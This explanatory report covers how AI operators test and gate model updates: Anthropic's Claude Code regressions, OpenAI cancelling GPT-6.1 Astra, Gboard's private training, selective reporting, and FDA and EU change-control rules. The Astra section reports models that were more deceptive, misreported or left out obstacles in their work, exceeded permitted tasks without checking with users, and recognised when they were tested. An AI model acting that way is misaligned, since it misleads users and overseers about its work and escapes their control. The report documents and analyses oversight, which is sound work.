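A routing fault that affects few requests hardly changes the average score. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and the share of correct answers among them fell from 90% to 45%, the overall score would fall by only 0.36 percentage points, which would take a very large test to detect. The operator would do better to check directly that each request reaches the intended server.

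Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the problematic conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

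Personal adapters would make errors harder to detect and investigate. The server has to select the right adapter for every request, and a gate that tests the adapter on a separate machine would miss a selection error. The operator may have no right to read the affected user's conversations. Recording the adapter's version and a checksum (a short code computed from the file) with every request would let engineers find such errors without reading any messages.

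#### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic reported another group of faults the following April. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from the instruction. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. The company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug from most staff who tried to reproduce it.

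Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce the quality of answers, it also plans to use gradual releases and waiting periods. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and one who doubted that Anthropic's report covered every problem. Outsiders cannot check whether it did without access to Anthropic's logs.

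### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from the company's own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

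Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra gave mixed results. The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. She also said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify those evaluations.

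The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o incident to let behaviour problems block a release. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep the other part of that promise, which was to act on concerns even without measurements to support them, because here it had measured the decline, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was wrong.

This kind of check covers much more than Cursor's quick search for regressions appears to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the earlier model, lists tests of jailbreaks, obedience to restrictions, honesty when a search tool fails, and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model, and outside evaluators could hardly repeat such work every five hours.

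The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). At Composer's rate, a model would get about 240 updates in the 50 days between the announcements of the cancellation and the replacement.

The new model did not improve in every area that had worried OpenAI. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell how much better a model had to be to pass.

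### Gboard's private training

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is a documented example of production training with formal privacy guarantees. Google uses federated learning with differential privacy to train the language models that suggest the next word as a person types.

Google trains the models in separate runs that last several days. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes a Spanish model that trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. A phone could take part at most once every 24 hours, which limited how often one person's text could influence the result. Users then receive a finished model, which doesn't change until Google releases another.

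By February 2024, Google had released more than 30 such models, according to its article *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. Their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest ε values strictly limit how well an attacker can infer whether particular data was used in training, but values above 10 guarantee almost no protection against this.

These guarantees cover everything a phone contributes to one training run, which is stronger than protecting each message individually. They weaken when the same person contributes to several models.

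Gboard's models are also much smaller than those behind agents. They have a few million weights, compared with 42 million in the rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, and they suggest words without taking actions. Google can also tolerate the noise because thousands of phones contribute to every round, which few companies could match.

### What companies choose to report

Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic chose which events and figures to report. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their accounts of GPT-4o and Claude after users complained publicly. A fault that users cannot see, such as a gradual loss of refusals or a leak of one customer's data to another, might never lead to such an account.

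We can't calculate a reliable failure rate from the published cases. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If that count includes the April update, one in five ended in a public rollback, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the others had faults that went unnoticed. Even with perfect records, one failure in five updates would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true failure rate.

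A company has little reason to publish an A/B test in which training made its product worse, so the gains Cursor reported may be better than its typical result. Published accounts of successful updates also seldom mention the candidates that a gate rejected, so they cannot show that the gate works.

A useful record would list every candidate update, the tests and thresholds that applied to it, the decision, and any fault found later. An outside reviewer could then count how many harmful updates were released and how long the operator took to notice them. The operator could provide this record without publishing users' conversations.

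### Approving changes in advance

In medicine, a regulator can review the rules for an update before anyone trains it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, however, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise specified future changes together with the device.

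The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. A **description of the changes**, specific enough for the agency to judge what the maker intends to alter.
2. A **modification protocol**, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
3. An **impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers their combined effect, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

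Suppose a program looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. The plan might let the maker release a version retrained for a second type if it still detects at least 90% of cases. Using the program to look for a different disease would change its purpose and require a new application.

The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but devices that learn continuously seem to be rare. The FDA wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had authorised by then typically used algorithms fixed before sale. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, but the list does not record which devices keep learning.

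An operator of adapters could voluntarily adopt the same structure. The plan would name the permitted sources of training data, the base model, the tests, and the largest allowed decline from both the original and the latest version. Considering changes together would address the kind of interaction that OpenAI suspects in GPT-4o. Approving the plan in advance would also prevent the operator from relaxing a threshold after a disappointing result.

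Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act similarly requires no new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system that keeps learning after release changes in ways its provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
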